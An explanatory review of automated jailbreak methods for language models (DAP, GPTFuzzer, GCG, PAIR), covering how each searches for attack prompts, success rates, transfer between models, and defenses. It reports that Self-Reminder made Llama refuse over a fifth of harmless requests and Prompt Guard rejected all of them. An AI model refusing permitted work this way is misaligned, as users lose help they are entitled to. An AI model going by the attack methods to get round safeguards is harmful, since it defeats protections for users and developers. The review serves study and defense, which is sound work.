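GPTFuzzer searches for reusable templates with a method adapted from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs. It starts with a pool of 77 human-written templates, then repeatedly picks one and has a language model rephrase, shorten or expand it, combine it with another, or write a new one in the same style. It adds variants that succeed to the pool and discards the rest.

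The starting pool gives GPTFuzzer a big advantage on some models. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the best of the 77 unaltered templates succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 20% of requests to Llama-2. DAP needs only a few examples, though the results above show that it also does better with good ones.

GCG, described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), adds a short string of tokens after the request and adjusts it to make the model more likely to begin its response by complying. At each step, the program uses gradients to find promising replacements for individual tokens, tests 512 altered strings and keeps the best one. Over 500 steps this comes to 256,000 evaluations, about a hundred times DAP's 2,500 queries.

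That ratio overstates the difference in computation. A GCG evaluation only measures how probable a short opening to the reply is, whereas each DAP query can generate a reply of up to 2,048 tokens. GCG can also optimize one string for use on many requests, which reduces the computation per request. When Zou and colleagues optimized a string on 25 requests, it worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2. A firmer difference is that GCG is a white-box attack and DAP is not.

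## Success rates, defenses and how such attacks fare in 2026

### Results in 2024

DAP worked on every model that Xiao and colleagues attacked, but its success rate varied widely between models. Without any attack, Vicuna answered 4% of the 50 requests and the other models answered none. The table gives the rates with DAP and the best template's rate on 470 requests not used in the search.

| Target model | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-1 on 470 new requests |
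|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 100.0% | 90.6% |
| Llama-2 | 70.0% | 87.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama-2 with its system prompt | 28.7% | 40.0% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.7% | 77.3% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 38.0% | 44.0% | 46.8% |

Llama-2's official system prompt, with its instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, cut the Top-1 rate by more than half. The November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 was about as vulnerable as the June release, with a Top-1 rate of 64.0% and a Top-5 rate of 80.7%.

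The search selected templates using the original 50 requests, so some drop on new ones was likely. The Top-1 rate fell by 6 to 11 points on three of the models but rose by nearly nine on GPT-4. The selection method can't explain that rise. The new requests may be easier for the attack, or 50 requests may be too few to measure the rate well. For a rate of 38%, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 25% to 52%.

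The 470 requests also include repeats. Chao and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests asked for the same thing, and they picked the 50 partly to avoid duplicates, so most of the repeats are presumably among the 470. On a third set, 100 questions that the GPTFuzzer team had collected, the Top-1 rates were 62.0% on Llama-2, 64.3% on GPT-3.5 and 58.0% on GPT-4. DAP's templates clearly work on requests that the search never used, but the rate for GPT-4 is much less certain, ranging from 38% to 58% depending on the requests.

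Templates also worked on models other than the one used to find them. Those found with GPT-4 as the target had a 68.0% success rate on Llama-2, close to the 70.0% for templates found on Llama-2 itself. GPT-4 was harder to attack this way, with Top-1 rates of 23.3% to 28.0% for templates found on the other three models.

### The comparison with PAIR

PAIR's reported success rate on GPT-4 is 62%, compared with 38% for DAP in Top-1 and 44% in Top-5. DAP's Top-1 rate is higher on GPT-3.5, at 66.7% against 60%, and on Llama-2 with its system prompt, at 28.7% against 10%. These comparisons are weak evidence about which method is better, because Xiao and colleagues copied PAIR's figures from Chao and colleagues, whose tests differed from theirs in several ways.

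The copied figures come from the first version of the PAIR paper, in October 2023. In those tests, GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a success, while DAP was judged by its own classifier. Chao and colleagues generated 150 tokens per reply, while Xiao and colleagues allowed 2,048. Xiao and colleagues attacked the June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Chao and colleagues don't say which releases they used. PAIR could also make up to 60 attempts per request, while DAP's Top-1 rate allows one.

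The earlier estimate of query use assumed PAIR's later limit of 90 queries per request. With the limit of 60, PAIR averaged about 33 queries per request on GPT-3.5 if every failed request used all 60. DAP would then use fewer total queries than PAIR after about 77 requests instead of 57.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

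The comparison between PAIR and DAP fails the first condition because the two methods made different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much extra attempts can matter. They sent Llama-2-7B-chat, one of DAP's targets, 160 requests from an earlier benchmark without a jailbreak, and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Many of the requests were mild, and the original benchmark had already reported a 31% success rate with a single reply to each, but repetition alone still seems to have raised the rate a lot. PAIR's advantage came from trying up to 60 different prompts rather than resampling replies to the same one, because its target ran at a setting meant to give the same reply to the same prompt.

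The second condition can fail even when both rates come from the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two chat models that each have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates could still be 46% and 60%, because the judge may mostly mistake successes for failures on the first model and failures for successes on the second. The same thing can happen with two attacks on one model. Comparing PAIR with DAP is even less reliable because their figures come from different judges. GPT-4 was wrong on about three in ten of the pairs that Xiao and colleagues used to test judges, so PAIR's figures could be too high or too low.

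Xiao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, calling the two methods "not directly comparable" because PAIR uses more queries per request. A fair test would run both on the same model releases and requests, with the same judge and a similar number of attempts.

Xiao and colleagues' comparison with GPTFuzzer is better evidence, because they ran that method themselves and both methods produce reusable templates. DAP's Top-1 rate was far higher on Llama-2 (70.0% against 24.0%) but lower on the June release of GPT-3.5 (66.7% against 87.3%). On the November release, DAP reached 64.0% and GPTFuzzer only 42.7%. They suspect that people had written many of GPTFuzzer's starting templates for the June release. On GPT-4, DAP reached 38.0% and GPTFuzzer 32.0%, a difference of three requests.

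### Defenses in the original tests

Xiao and colleagues also tested three defenses. Self-Reminder surrounds the user's message with text that reminds the model to respond responsibly. In-context Defense adds examples of refusals to the prompt to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a prompt's wording is and blocks prompts that score above a threshold.

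| Target model | No defense, Top-1 | Self-Reminder, Top-1 | In-context Defense, Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 80.7% | 94.7% |
| Llama-2 | 70.0% | 24.7% | 40.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.7% | 20.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4 | 38.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |

The perplexity filter changed none of the success rates. Such a filter can catch attacks like GCG, whose added strings look nothing like ordinary writing, but DAP's templates are fluent prose.

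For Self-Reminder and In-context Defense, the researchers reran the search with the defense in place, so the attacker model could look for templates that got around it. This is a harder test than reusing the old templates, which might fail only because they were tailored to the undefended model. The two defenses still cut the success rate sharply on every model except Vicuna, which may have had too little safety training for a reminder to reinforce. On Llama-2, Self-Reminder reduced the rate to 24.7%, close to the 28.7% with Meta's system prompt, as one would expect, since both add a safety instruction to the input.

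Neither Self-Reminder nor In-context Defense stopped DAP completely, and using five templates worked better than using one. The Top-5 success rate was still 31.3% on GPT-3.5 with Self-Reminder and 66.7% on Llama-2 with In-context Defense.

The Self-Reminder results are also relevant to how DAP works. The reminder is general and doesn't point out the harmful request, so if it made GPT-4 refuse, GPT-4 could presumably find the request despite the main task. That would suggest distraction isn't the whole explanation. But, as in the ablation, some of the drop in success rate could come from useless replies instead of refusals.

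### What these defenses cost

Xiao and colleagues doubted that Self-Reminder and In-context Defense were practical, because earlier work had found that these defenses made models less helpful and more expensive to run. In the example they cite, Self-Reminder lowered Vicuna-33B's win rate from 83.0% to 64.0% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

Tests on newer models gave more mixed results. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both defenses on two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. The utility score below averages a judge model's ratings of each answer's relevance, quality and helpfulness. The refusal columns include partial refusals.

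| Defense | Qwen, utility | Qwen, refusals | Llama, utility | Llama, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 8.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 81.6% | 4.8% | 75.3% | 22.0% |
| In-context Defense | 72.9% | 7.6% | 76.5% | 7.2% |

Self-Reminder improved Qwen's answers by this measure and barely changed Llama's overall score, so a 19-point loss like the one reported for Vicuna-33B is not inevitable. But it also made Llama refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests, which a developer who looked only at answer quality would miss.

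Mia and colleagues also ran nine jailbreak methods, not including DAP, against Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. The average success rate was 34.0% with no defense, 6.4% with Self-Reminder and 20.2% with In-context Defense. DeepInception is probably the closest of the nine to DAP because it also hides a request inside a larger scenario. Its success rate fell from 42% to 8% with Self-Reminder and to 16% with In-context Defense. In-context Defense lowered AutoDAN's success rate only from 76% to 66%. Another defense, Prompt Guard, stopped all nine attacks but also rejected all 250 harmless requests.

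### Classifier safeguards

The 2024 tests didn't include a separate classifier that checks whether a prompt or reply is harmful. (The perplexity filter checks only how natural the wording is.) This omission is important because such a classifier can block a harmful exchange even when the target model fails to refuse.

An output classifier, which reads the model's reply, seems well suited to catching DAP attacks. Memory reframing should make a successful reply a fairly plain answer to a harmful request, and DAP's own judge, also an output classifier, was very accurate in testing. A deployed filter might do worse because it would have to avoid blocking a huge number of ordinary conversations. Attackers could also search for replies the filter misses, much as DAP's search exploited errors in GPTFuzzer's judge.

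Input classifiers read the prompt, so they have to find the harmful request inside the main task. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) describes a system in which a separate language model assesses each prompt repeatedly until it reaches high confidence, then blocks the prompt or passes it on. The researchers tested it on prompts with scrambled words, random capitals and other character noise, which are very unlike DAP's fluent templates. An elaborate main task might distract the screening model too, but that model only has to assess the prompt, and DAP leaves the request in readable text.

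Mia and colleagues warn that output classifiers may miss concealed intent. These classifiers also act too late to undo anything an AI agent has already done with its tools. In a test of TRACE, an attack on an agent's planning, a defense called Self-Eval reduced harmful final replies from 11.5% to zero, but 93.6% of the plans were still unsafe. DAP was tested only on single replies in a chat, so its results provide no evidence about agents.

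### Related attacks on newer models

A limited search found no later test of DAP under that name or as Tastle, so the evidence about newer models comes from related attacks.

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests, as Franco (2026) reports in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Against Claude Opus 4.8, PAIR succeeded in 7.66% of attempts. Six fixed methods, including text encoding and role-play in the style of "Do Anything Now", succeeded in 0.17%. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models classified it as harmful. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that an automated scorer had reported during PAIR's attack on Opus 4.8.

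Part of the gap between PAIR's 7.66% success rate and the fixed methods' 0.17% comes from how Franco counts attempts. A PAIR attempt is a whole search for one request, with up to 12 rounds in each of 8 streams. Each fixed method gets a single try per request, and every try counts as a separate attempt. The fixed methods succeeded 80 times in 46,956 tries, so even if every success was on a different request, they worked on only about 1.0% of the requests. PAIR still did much better, though it covered only 38 of the study's 55 harm subcategories.

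However, an attack doesn't always need feedback to work on a recent model. Franco also tested persuasive rewordings, trying each one once without revising it after a refusal. They succeeded on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.42% to Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% to the newer Fable 5.1. A different attacker model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 requests and found that role-play and template attacks were among the most effective. This is compatible with the very low rate for fixed methods, because the benchmark included only fixed attacks that use a single message. It had no adaptive attacks like PAIR, so template attacks could rank near the top and still be much weaker than adaptive ones.

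The results also depend on which models are tested. Across all eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. The average increase for the three smaller models was about 21 percentage points. Three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked. They may have recognized the attacks or failed to follow the altered prompts. Maple and colleagues call the difference between small and large models preliminary because they tested so few. It fits the other evidence, though, since fixed methods rarely worked on Claude, while DeepInception succeeded 42% of the time on the small Llama-3.1-8B.

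The percentages from Maple and colleagues are hard to trust because their automated evaluator often disagreed with human labels. It marked 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. According to the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, an evaluator with those error rates would on average report at least 37.9% of replies as unsafe, even if every reply were safe. The benchmark result was 18.65%, so the evaluator must have marked safe replies as unsafe far less often in the main tests than in the labeled sample. Its true error rate in those tests is unknown, so the true size of the increase under attack is also unknown.

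DAP belongs partly to both the fixed and the adaptive groups, because its search adapts templates to a particular target model but the finished templates are fixed. The 0.17% rate on Opus 4.8 is therefore more relevant to templates left over from 2024 than to a new search against a current model. PAIR's 7.66% is also a poor estimate for a new search, because PAIR adapts its prompts to each request as well as to the target model.
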